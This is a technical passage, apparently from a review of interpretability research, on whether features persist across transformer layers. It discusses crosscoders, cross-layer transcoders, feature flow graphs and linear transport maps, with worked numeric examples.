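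Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on half its tokens and only at layer 9 on the rest. Its average layer is 6, and it is always active 3 layers from that average, so its pooled variance is 9. Its variance within each token is 0. In a 12-layer model whose total activity is spread evenly, Var(*L*) is 11.9, so this feature has a pooled ratio of 0.76 and a within-token ratio of 0. A feature that is equally active at both layers on every token has the same pooled ratio but a within-token ratio of 1.

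Lawson and colleagues found that a typical feature could appear at many layers, but on any one token it was active over a narrow range of them. The pooled ratio was between 54% and 88%, broadly rising with model size, while the within-token ratio was only about 1% to 10%. On an example prompt, most features were active at a single layer. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

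The low within-token ratio is compatible with features that last for several layers, because variance grows with the square of the range. A feature that is equally active at *n* consecutive layers has a within-token variance of (*n*² − 1)/12, or 1.25 for four layers. If such a feature starts at a random layer of a 24-layer model each time it fires, its pooled variance is about 38 and its within-token ratio is only 3%.

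The design may also make features look shorter-lived than they are. A feature that weakens slightly can drop out of the top 32 even though the stream still contains it. A concept whose direction drifts will be represented by different features at different layers, as in the toy network. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by comparing the decoder directions within each dictionary, and found high cosines only slightly more often than among random vectors. But the SAE is unlikely to learn two features that point the same way, since one could serve both layers. This check would miss duplicates that exist because a concept's direction has changed.

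Lawson and colleagues also tried to correct for drift with a tuned lens, which learns a linear map and an offset to translate each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates. This should have kept features active across more layers. The within-token ratio did rise, but the pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41%, and they describe the overall results as qualitatively similar. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because a smaller pooled variance makes the within-token ratio larger even if nothing changes within a token. The lens is also trained to predict the model's final output, which doesn't guarantee that it aligns individual features. Drift could therefore still explain much of the switching.

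The ratios don't show why a feature appears at different layers on different tokens. The model may detect a concept early in some contexts and late in others, or it may reuse the direction for something unrelated. To tell which, one would need to look at the text on which the feature fires at each layer.

### Sharing an SAE among similar layers

Lawson and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs for three Pythia models on layers the SAEs weren't trained on. Each SAE worked best on its own layer, while a multi-layer SAE was more consistent across layers. In Pythia-410M, reconstruction error changed sharply between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5, which suggests that some pairs of neighbouring layers are much less alike than others.

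*Group-SAE* (2024) uses these differences to group similar layers, then trains one SAE for each group. It measures the angles between layers' activations on 10 million tokens and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until a chosen number of groups remains. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this shortens training considerably while preserving reconstruction accuracy and interpretability.

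The argument for grouping layers is that activations separated by a small angle tend to activate similar features. This is reasonable for the strongest features, but when two vectors have a cosine of 0.95, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other still has 31% of its length, and that part could represent new features. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the layers share features either. A dictionary of 16,000 features could contain a separate set of 4,000 for each of four layers and reconstruct every layer well. A shared SAE is evidence of persistence only if the same features fire at several layers on the same tokens.

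### A separate direction at each layer

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, allow a feature's direction to change. The encoder reads all the layers together and gives each feature a single activation, and a separate decoder then rebuilds each layer:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$$

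Here $a^{\ell}(x)$ is the activation vector at layer *ℓ*. In the toy network, one crosscoder feature with activation *s* can represent the city at all three layers, using the three directions as its decoder vectors. The crosscoder builds in the same-inputs criterion because each feature has one activation shared by all the layers.

A crosscoder gives each feature only one activation per token, so it can't show a feature switching on at layer 5 and off at layer 9. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design and dropped it partly for this reason. They also doubted that the same set of features would describe a token at every depth, since attention keeps bringing in information from elsewhere in the text.

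Like any method that matches features by the inputs they activate on, a crosscoder can use one feature for two concepts that always occur together, such as the word "Paris" at early layers and "a place in France" at later ones. A long decoder vector at layer 14 therefore shows only that the feature's activity predicts something at that layer, which may not be the same concept as at earlier layers.

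The training loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert a^{\ell}(x) - \hat{a}^{\ell}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{\ell} \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$$

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A feature pays for the length of its decoder vector at each layer. With an activation of 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 at four layers, it costs 2 × 4 = 8 (times *λ*), exactly as much as four separate features with the same activation. Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining the four vectors into one long vector and penalising its length, which is √4 = 2. The cost would then be only 4, so sharing would be cheaper. They chose the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and is better suited to finding features specific to one layer.

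They tested the design on an 18-layer language model, comparing one crosscoder for the whole residual stream with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. The layers must therefore share a good deal of structure, which separate SAEs use duplicate features to represent. At large training budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

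The crosscoder looked even better when compared by the number of features active across the whole model. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method, because a feature that spans all 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder and up to 18 times in separate SAEs.

Most features' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. Some shrank abruptly away from that layer, but many features still had substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers. Features also don't seem to span one typical number of layers, because when each was restricted to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved fairly steadily as the window widened, with no obvious best size.

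The decoder directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the vectors were long. Some features kept a fairly steady direction for as long as they were strong, while others lasted through the whole model but changed direction quickly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream doesn't simply relay these features unchanged. They describe the work as preliminary. It covers a single model, and a second training run could produce different features.

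### Features that several layers build together

Crosscoders were also meant to find cross-layer superposition, where the neurons that produce a feature are spread over several MLPs. If a computation takes two steps and the model has 18 layers, neighbouring MLPs can work on the same step in parallel, almost as if they were one wide layer.

Suppose a feature's strength in the residual stream is 0.3 after layer 5, 0.6 after layer 6 and 1.0 after layer 7. In one possible circuit, the MLPs in all three layers read the same earlier features and each adds part of the feature. In another, layer 5 computes the feature, and layers 6 and 7 detect and amplify it. A crosscoder would find the same decoder lengths in both cases.

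Lindsey and colleagues therefore don't treat gradual formation as proof of cross-layer superposition. If someone removed layer 5's contribution, the feature would still reach 0.7 in the side-by-side circuit but would disappear in the amplifying circuit. The distinction matters for persistence because the later layers depend on layer 5's copy only in the amplifying circuit.

### When decoder lengths mislead

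The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors may be an unreliable measure of how many layers it persists through. The evidence comes from crosscoders that compare two models, which have a decoder for each model instead of each layer. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard L1 penalty can produce zero-length vectors even for features that both models share. A zero-length vector is therefore not reliable evidence that a model lacks the feature, although researchers had interpreted it that way.

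This can happen through complete shrinkage. If a feature contributes an amount *t* to an activation vector, the crosscoder learns a contribution *u* that minimises (*t* − *u*)² + *λu*. If we ignore all other features, the best *u* is *t* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 0.4, true contributions of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.15 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The weakest contribution disappears from the decoder and becomes part of the reconstruction error.

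The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is no larger for two separate features than for a shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which a supposedly chat-only feature and a supposedly base-only feature had identical directions.

They trained their crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To check a chat-only feature, they took its direction in the chat model and found the scale at which it best fitted the base model's activations. They then divided this scale by the best scale for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one. Many of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed this kind of check. This problem largely disappeared with BatchTopK, which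 keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise decoder length.

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues has the same form of penalty, with layers in place of models. Shrinkage would make a slowly fading feature seem to end too early, and decoupling would make one persistent feature look like a loss followed by a new arrival. That both would exaggerate turnover is an inference from the loss function. Minder and colleagues tested for the L1 artefact only between models, and there seems to be no published test across layers. Their check would need changing to work across layers, because it assumes that a shared feature has the same direction on both sides. This is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but much less so for layers 5 and 15.

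*fmxcoders* did test crosscoders across layers, but with BatchTopK, so its results don't settle the question. It covered eight layers from the middle of each of four language models and compared two measures of how many layers a feature involves. Both have the form

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}$$

which is 1 if everything comes from one layer and 8 if all eight contribute equally. In norm coherence, $S_i^{\ell}$ is the length of the feature's decoder vector at layer *ℓ*. In functional coherence, it is the relative change in the feature's activation when the encoder's input from layer *ℓ* is set to zero. In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 but functional coherence was only about 2. The decoders wrote to nearly all the layers, while the encoders depended mostly on one or two.

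The paper treats this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. But low functional coherence is hard to interpret as evidence about persistence, because the encoder can detect a feature present at all eight layers using only the layer where it is clearest. BatchTopK also doesn't penalize long decoder vectors, so high norm coherence isn't strong evidence of persistence either. The difference in penalties may partly explain why features faded with depth in one study and had nearly even decoder lengths in the other, although the studies also used different layers.

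To address this, the paper proposes factorising the weights so that each feature's weights at different layers come from a shared set of components. Another version also hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability during training. Only this masked version increased functional coherence, to about twice the original level. The table gives each design's average F1 score (higher is better) when its features were used for six text classification tasks.

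| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised version without masking scored highest on every model, even though its features still depended on only about two layers in Pythia-410M. The features' usefulness evidently did not come from reading many layers. The increase in functional coherence is unsurprising, because masking trains the encoder to cope with the kind of disruption that the measure applies.

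### One feature in place of a chain

Cross-layer transcoders are designed for tracing circuits. An ordinary transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

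$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer *ℓ*, $a^{\ell}$ now stands for the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training these models, explains the design by the intuition that features can persist across layers while being transformed.

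A feature's decoder vectors here describe what the MLPs add to the stream, whereas in a crosscoder they describe what the stream contains. If layer 3 writes a vector that stays in the stream unchanged to the end, its feature needs a decoder vector only at layer 3. Several long decoder vectors mean that later MLPs keep adding something when the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers and others write to every layer up to the last, with most in between.

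A cross-layer transcoder can greatly shorten circuits. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features at layer 1. For an analogy prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. A shorter path is easier to read, and it avoids breaks in the chain where one layer's dictionary lacks the feature.

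Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. On a set of prompts that left out the easiest predictions, the modified model gave the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Cross-layer transcoders did better on this test than separate transcoders for each layer. However, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds performed very similarly when they replaced MLPs in an image model. The paper continued with the cross-layer kind because it shows how much each layer contributes to later ones.

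### Steps that disappear from the circuit

The same shortening can hide real computation. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it misrepresents the original model if the model does work this way.

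The toy network has the same problem. A single layer-5 feature with activation *s* can write *s* × (−0.4, 0.8, 0) to the layer-5 output and *s* × (−0.6, 0.2, 0) to the layer-6 output. This reproduces the outputs of both MLPs exactly. But the real layer-6 neuron reads the stream after layer 5 has changed it, and the replacement has no layer-6 feature that does this.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training rewards such shortcuts. It tests this on a small network with a known two-step circuit. The first layer compares the inputs within each of two pairs, and the second checks whether the inputs differ in both pairs. The cross-layer transcoder learned to produce both layers' outputs from first-layer features alone. Its circuit goes directly from the inputs to the answer, omitting the intermediate comparisons that the real network uses.

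The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature costs

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert\, a_i\right)$$

where *c* is a constant and $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ joins all the feature's decoder vectors into one. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the value inside the tanh is 2, so the cost is 0.964*λ*. A second decoder vector of the same length multiplies the joined length by √2, which raises the cost to 0.993*λ*, or by about 3%. Adding a separate feature at the later layer would double it. The crosscoder penalty of Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, charges the same for both.

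The group that made this argument also found signs of the bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while transcoders trained separately for each layer had about the same number at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer circuits came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models, but it is what the shortcut theory predicts.

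Studying persistence requires knowing which features exist at the layers in between, so a circuit with the right outputs isn't enough if its mechanism differs from the model's. Such a circuit may be good enough for predicting the model's behaviour, as long as its predictions are also right on new inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text, and matching every layer's MLP output instead of only the final answer, will keep the transcoder's mechanisms similar to the model's, but neither guarantees this. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, argues that transcoders can diverge from a model's mechanism even with this layer-by-layer matching, and illustrates this with a network that computes absolute values.

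Testing the circuits by intervention is the better defence. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the size of the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the circuit predicted. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The circuits are therefore less reliable over the long distances that claims about persistence usually concern.

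This bias also affects how to read studies that use these tools. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features make concepts such as toxicity detectable in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They report that circuits for different prompts share a core of features that become active early and persist through the network. This may be true of the models, but a cross-layer transcoder biased toward early features could produce the same pattern. Repeating the analysis with a separate transcoder for each layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

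### What researchers can use now

Researchers use both kinds of transcoder. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, the open-source library Circuit Tracer began with separate transcoders for each layer and later added cross-layer ones. The research groups EleutherAI and Goodfire built their own tools for cross-layer circuits.

The broadest public collection of multi-layer dictionaries is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. It has crosscoders for all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). A cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder for every pair of layers, so its parameter count grows with the square of the model's depth.

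| | Crosscoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 models | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M, 1B |
| Layers covered | Four | All |
| Features | About 64,000 to 1 million | About 256,000 or 512,000 |
| Target number of active features | 50 or 150 | 50 or 150 |

The crosscoders cover layers at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, which are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. A crosscoder can show that a feature spans layers 16 and 31, but not whether its direction changed gradually or all at once between them.

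Each feature in the Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders reads from a single layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so it can't use later layers to explain earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder with a similar restriction needed three to four times as many features to match an unrestricted one. The basic Gemma Scope 2 penalty counts active features instead of adding up decoder lengths. This should avoid the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues found, but the penalty doesn't rise when a feature adds a decoder vector for another layer, which may encourage features to span more layers than they should.

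To save computation, McDougall and colleagues start from SAEs they had already trained for single layers. Simply combining these gave many near-duplicate features from different layers. They therefore go through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards, and each time they select a feature, they rule out its closest counterpart in each later SAE. The closest counterpart is the feature whose encoder row has the largest dot product with the earlier feature's decoder direction. Training then adjusts the combined model, but the decoder directions stay fairly close to where they started.

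Training therefore begins with a matching step again. As with the output and input vectors of neurons, a large dot product may mean that the earlier feature drives the later one, not that the two match, so this step could also rule out new features. McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether persistent features can be matched across adjacent layers and how multi-layer models could help.

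## Testing whether a feature was carried forward or recomputed

Matching alone can't show whether the residual stream carried a feature from one layer to the next or a block wrote it again. One way to tell is to take the feature's direction *d* at the later layer and measure how much of each term in the update lies along it:

$$d \cdot x^{(\ell+1)} = d \cdot x^{(\ell)} + d \cdot \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

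In these four invented cases, the feature always ends up with a strength of 10.

| Case | Incoming stream | Attention adds | MLP adds | Outgoing stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Topped up | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Erased and rewritten | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Newly written | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first three cases, the dictionaries at both layers could contain the feature with the same direction and perfectly correlated activations. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring how much of the feature's activation at the later layer was carried forward and how much was recomputed.

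The accounting doesn't explain why a block wrote what it did. In the second case, the MLP may detect the feature and add more of it, like the neurons Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment neurons. Or it may compute the extra 4 from something else in the stream. Removing the incoming 6 would distinguish the two, because the extra 4 would disappear only if the MLP was amplifying the incoming feature.

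Droste and colleagues used both kinds of test on SAE features. They encoded the stream after a layer twice with the same SAE, the second time with the MLP's output subtracted. If a feature's activation is the same both times, that MLP didn't change it. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, they removed features from the incoming stream and measured the effect on features in the MLP's output. In 92% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, the removal changed the MLP feature by at least two of its standard deviations. These pairs came from a search for strong interactions, so the percentage isn't typical of all features, but it shows that an MLP's output can depend heavily on features already in the stream.

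### Tracing a feature's origin with flow graphs

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues developed a method that needs only SAE weights, in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They start from a feature in the stream after a layer and look for its closest match in three other dictionaries, for the stream before the layer (R), the MLP's output (M) and the attention output (A). If *d* is the feature's decoder direction and $d_k^{(P)}$ are the directions in dictionary *P*, all of length 1, the score is

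$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}$$

The three scores suggest where the feature came from.

| Match in the previous stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried forward |
| High | High | Processed by the block |
| Low | High | Newborn |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The cut-offs for "high" and "low" differ between layers. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a flow graph, which traces a feature back towards the start of the network and shows where MLP or attention features may have contributed.

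The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and its public SAEs. The public attention SAEs work on vectors with 2,048 coordinates, but the residual stream has 2,304, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own attention SAEs.

They also checked the matches on real text, because features with similar directions aren't always active together. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five tokens from each sample. For every active stream feature, they recorded which of its three matches were also active. The cosine scores differed between the resulting groups largely as expected. For example, features with an active MLP match but no active stream match tended to have a high MLP score and a low stream score.

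The largest group, however, had no active match, so the method did not explain where those features came from. A feature could also change groups from token to token, so "carried" or "newborn" describes one occurrence of a feature better than the feature itself.

### Removing the predecessor

To test whether these matches were causes, Laptev and colleagues removed them. If the matched predecessor has activation *a* and decoder direction *p*, the intervention changes the vector *h* that contains it to

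$$h' = h + (r - 1)\, a\, p$$

where *r* = 0 removes the feature, *r* = 1 leaves it alone and larger values strengthen it. They ran the test at layers 6, 12 and 18 on 35 texts, using five tokens per text and up to 25 active features per token and layer, or 13,106 features in all. For each one, they recorded whether it switched off and how far its activation fell.

They chose the predecessor in four ways: the nearest match by cosine, the partner from a one-to-one permutation (as in SAE Match), all five nearest matches together, or one of those five at random. Picking at random worked much less well than using the nearest match. Removing all five worked about as well as removing only the nearest when the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output. The two methods differed mainly when both a stream feature and a block feature were involved. In a separate test that rebuilt layer 15's stream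 from layer 14's features, nearest matches also explained more of the variance than one-to-one matches.

Part of the advantage over random choice follows from geometry. Removing a predecessor with an activation of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 with the target lowers the vector's strength along the target direction by 9. If the cosine is 0.3, the drop is only 3. The layer's response to the removal is more informative, because a layer that recomputed the feature from other information would restore it.

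Some layers may both carry a feature forward and recompute it. When a feature had active predecessors in both the stream and a block, switching it off usually required removing all of them. In many cases, the feature was as likely to stay active with no matched predecessor as to switch off. When it stayed active, its activity must have come from features that the matching had missed.

When a feature had predecessors in both the residual stream and the MLP output, removing the one in the stream often switched off the one in the MLP output too. This suggests that the MLP was reading the old copy and writing another, so the feature was both carried forward and rewritten.

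### How origins change with depth

In layers 0 to 5 of Gemma 2 2B, most features either had no active match or had one only in the previous stream. The mix of origins was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. In layers 16 to 25, features matched only to the stream became more common, while those matched only to the MLP became less common after a brief rise at layer 18. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that later layers create fewer new features.

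Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with its layers dividing into 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31. Features originated in attention much more often than in Gemma, and they suspect this is because their Gemma attention SAEs were poorly trained. The estimated share of newborn features therefore depends on the quality of all three dictionaries.

Csordás and colleagues provide independent support for the late-layer result. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, although it still affected the model's prediction. If late layers hardly depend on each other's outputs, they probably don't preserve features by repeatedly reading and rewriting them. The residual stream more likely carries the features forward, though late layers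 could still recompute a feature from information written by earlier layers.

### The particle-physics graph

One flow graph traces a layer 24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model back to layer 0. From layer 8 to layer 16, nearly every match concerns particle physics or its measurements, with high stream scores and low MLP scores. At layer 17, the stream score falls to 0.48, while an MLP feature for theoretical physics and gauge theories scores 0.79. The stream features then shift from measurements towards theory.

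The particle-physics feature at layer 7 shows a similar break. It has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its nearest match in the previous residual stream, a feature for dark matter detection. Laptev and colleagues describe the layer-7 and layer-17 features as processed, with the MLP adding meaning to something already in the stream.

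A stream score of 0.30 and an MLP score of 0.82 better fit the table's definition of a newborn feature. In some of their steering experiments, the researchers cut the graph wherever the stream score fell below 0.5, which would break this graph at both layers. The earliest matches are weaker still. At layer 0, the nearest stream feature concerns neglect or care in family relationships. A nearest-neighbour search always returns a match, however weak, so an unbroken path from layer 0 to layer 24 isn't evidence of one continuous feature.

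### Steering at several layers

Flow graphs can also supply features for steering. In one experiment, Laptev and colleagues tried to suppress scientific concepts in Gemma's continuations of a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They began with ten features at layers 3 to 24, built a flow graph from each, and weakened the related features. GPT-4o mini graded the text for the topic and for coherence, and the combined score was

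$$(1 - \text{topic score}) \times \text{coherence}$$

One experiment compared intervening on only the ten original features, on all the graph features at one layer, and on the graph features at that layer and every earlier one. The last of these worked best, and both graph-based methods were less sensitive than the first to the choice of intervention strength. Weakening a topic slightly at many layers may disturb the model less than removing it forcefully at one.

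For the opposite task, they strengthened features for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, starting from layer 12. Cumulative steering usually made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent. In a small further test on research methods, layer 5 was the best single layer to steer, though it contained none of the original features. They hadn't tuned the settings carefully for this test.

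These results show that flow graphs find useful features for steering. They are weaker evidence that the graphs trace a feature's history, because the multi-layer versions also change more features. A better control would change the same number of topic-related features at the same layers without using the graph to choose them.

A more direct test of whether a late feature was carried forward is to add its vector at an earlier layer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) did this with a layer-28 feature in Gemma 2 9B that influences how the model handles conflicting knowledge. Adding the vector to the residual stream at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. Nearby layers also had features with very similar directions. The paper concludes that these features work by adding the same pattern directly to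 the stream, while less similar features in more distant layers activate the layer-28 feature through additional computation.

This is good evidence that the intervening layers can carry the vector. It doesn't show that they normally do, because the model may usually compute the feature only at layer 26 or later. The paper estimates that the pattern mainly forms and acts between layers 26 and 29.

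### Predicting later features with a linear map

Flow graphs compare directions. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, instead tested whether a later feature's strength could be predicted from an earlier stream vector using only a linear map. For the stream vector $v_\ell$ at layer *ℓ* and a jump of *k* layers, the prediction is

$$\hat{v}_{\ell+k} = T\, v_\ell + b$$

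They fitted the matrix *T* and offset *b* by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They then measured the true and predicted vectors along a feature's decoder direction *d*:

$$a_{\mathrm{true}} = d \cdot v_{\ell+k}, \qquad a_{\mathrm{pred}} = d \cdot \hat{v}_{\ell+k}$$

Each feature's score is its R², which compares the prediction errors with the variation in the true values:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(a_{\mathrm{true},t} - a_{\mathrm{pred},t}\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(a_{\mathrm{true},t} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{true}}\right)^2}$$

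If the true strengths on three tokens are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions are 2.5, 4 and 5.5, R² is 1 − 0.5/8 = 0.94. Szablewski and Masiak treat a high R² as a sign of linear transport, and a low one as a sign that later layers created the feature by nonlinear computation.

Szablewski and Masiak used 250,000 tokens and the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For jumps of one and four layers ending at layer 10, many features had an R² above 0.95. Scores generally fell as the jump grew, and were lower for features in later layers. For features at layer 21, however, the average score was lowest for a jump of ten layers and rose for longer jumps, which they do not explain.

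The scores cover a favourable selection of features. The researchers chose about 5% of each layer's dictionary, preferring coherent features with clear effects. They scored each one only on tokens where it was active, and excluded features with fewer than ten activations or an R² of −1 or below.

Late layers could keep most features while adjusting their strengths nonlinearly. This would fit both the lower R² scores in later layers and the flow graphs, which suggest that those layers mostly carry existing features. A flow graph counts a feature as carried if its match in the previous stream is active, even if its strength changes a lot, but R² is low if the strength changes unpredictably.

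#### How many directions take part

Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how much of the stream takes part in linear transport. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the direction in the earlier stream and the direction in the later stream that correlate most strongly, then the next most strongly correlated pair, and so on. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair *i*, the effective dimension is

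$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

The table gives the results for jumps ending at layer 10.

| Jump | Effective dimension | Share of the 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 layers | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 layers | 1,291 | 56% |

The formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are, so the 56% in the last row does not mean that 56% of the stream survives ten layers. Four pairs with squared correlations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective dimension of 2. If all four squared correlations are 0.1, the effective dimension is 0.4²/0.04 = 4, the maximum, although every direction is hard to predict. The average squared correlation would better measure how much survives.

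#### What the map counts as transport

Szablewski and Masiak tested their map on the model itself by replacing the true stream vector with the predicted one at five of the 256 positions in each text and measuring the increase in next-token prediction error. They used the increase from replacing the vector with zeros as an upper limit. The predicted vectors caused less than 1.2% of that limit for jumps of fewer than five layers and 7.1% for a jump of ten. When they replaced the vectors at every position, the increase was at most 13.5%.

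The map preserves much of what the model needs, but zeros are a very easy baseline to beat. A more useful baseline would be the earlier stream vector, passed on unchanged. If that did almost as well as the map, the residual connection alone would explain most of the result.

The same baseline would help with the R² scores, because a linear map can predict a feature well even when the layers have substantially rewritten it. In the toy network from the first section, two MLPs turn the city direction from (1, 0, 0) at layer 5 to (0, 1, 0) at layer 7. A matrix that moves the first coordinate into the second predicts the layer-7 feature perfectly, so its R² is 1, although none of the original vector remains. A high R² therefore shows that the later feature is a linear function of the earlier stream, but doesn't show that the stream carried the feature forward.

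Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that a feature also counts as transported if it is a new linear combination of several earlier ones, so the method underestimates how many features are new. It has the opposite bias for features that attention copies from other tokens, such as the previous word. These would look newly created because the map only links vectors at the same position. The study covers only one model.

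### What one MLP passes on

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder across a single MLP block. Its encoder takes the residual stream just before the MLP as input, and its decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Each feature therefore has two decoder vectors, and their relative lengths show whether the feature appears mainly in the stream, mainly in the MLP's output, or in both.

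The features fell into three groups: those found only before the MLP, those found both before and after it, and those found only after it. The features found only after the MLP are the clearest candidates for new computation, because the MLP writes them but the crosscoder doesn't use them to reconstruct the incoming residual stream.

The residual connection usually carries features in the before-only group forward without the MLP's help, though they are easy to mistake for lost features. If the MLP were cancelling one of them, that feature would also appear in the MLP's output.

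When a shared feature is active in the stream, the MLP adds another vector to it. This vector's direction usually has a fairly low correlation with the feature's existing direction, as described in the first section, so adding it usually turns the feature as well as strengthening or weakening it. For example, if the added vector is half as long as the original and has a cosine of 0.2 with it, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.91 with the original, a turn of about 24 degrees in one layer. Several such turns could produce the drift that Lindsey and colleagues saw in their larger crosscoder.

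The correlation also varied widely between features, and the definition of "shared" was loose, including any feature for which the output's share of the total decoder length was between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

If layers simply added features for later layers to use, their outputs should be roughly perpendicular or point in similar directions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers often do the opposite. They defined a layer's contribution as everything it adds to the stream,

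$$c_i = x^{(i+1)} - x^{(i)}$$

and averaged the cosine between the contributions of each pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. (Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, compared each layer's output with the whole stream.)

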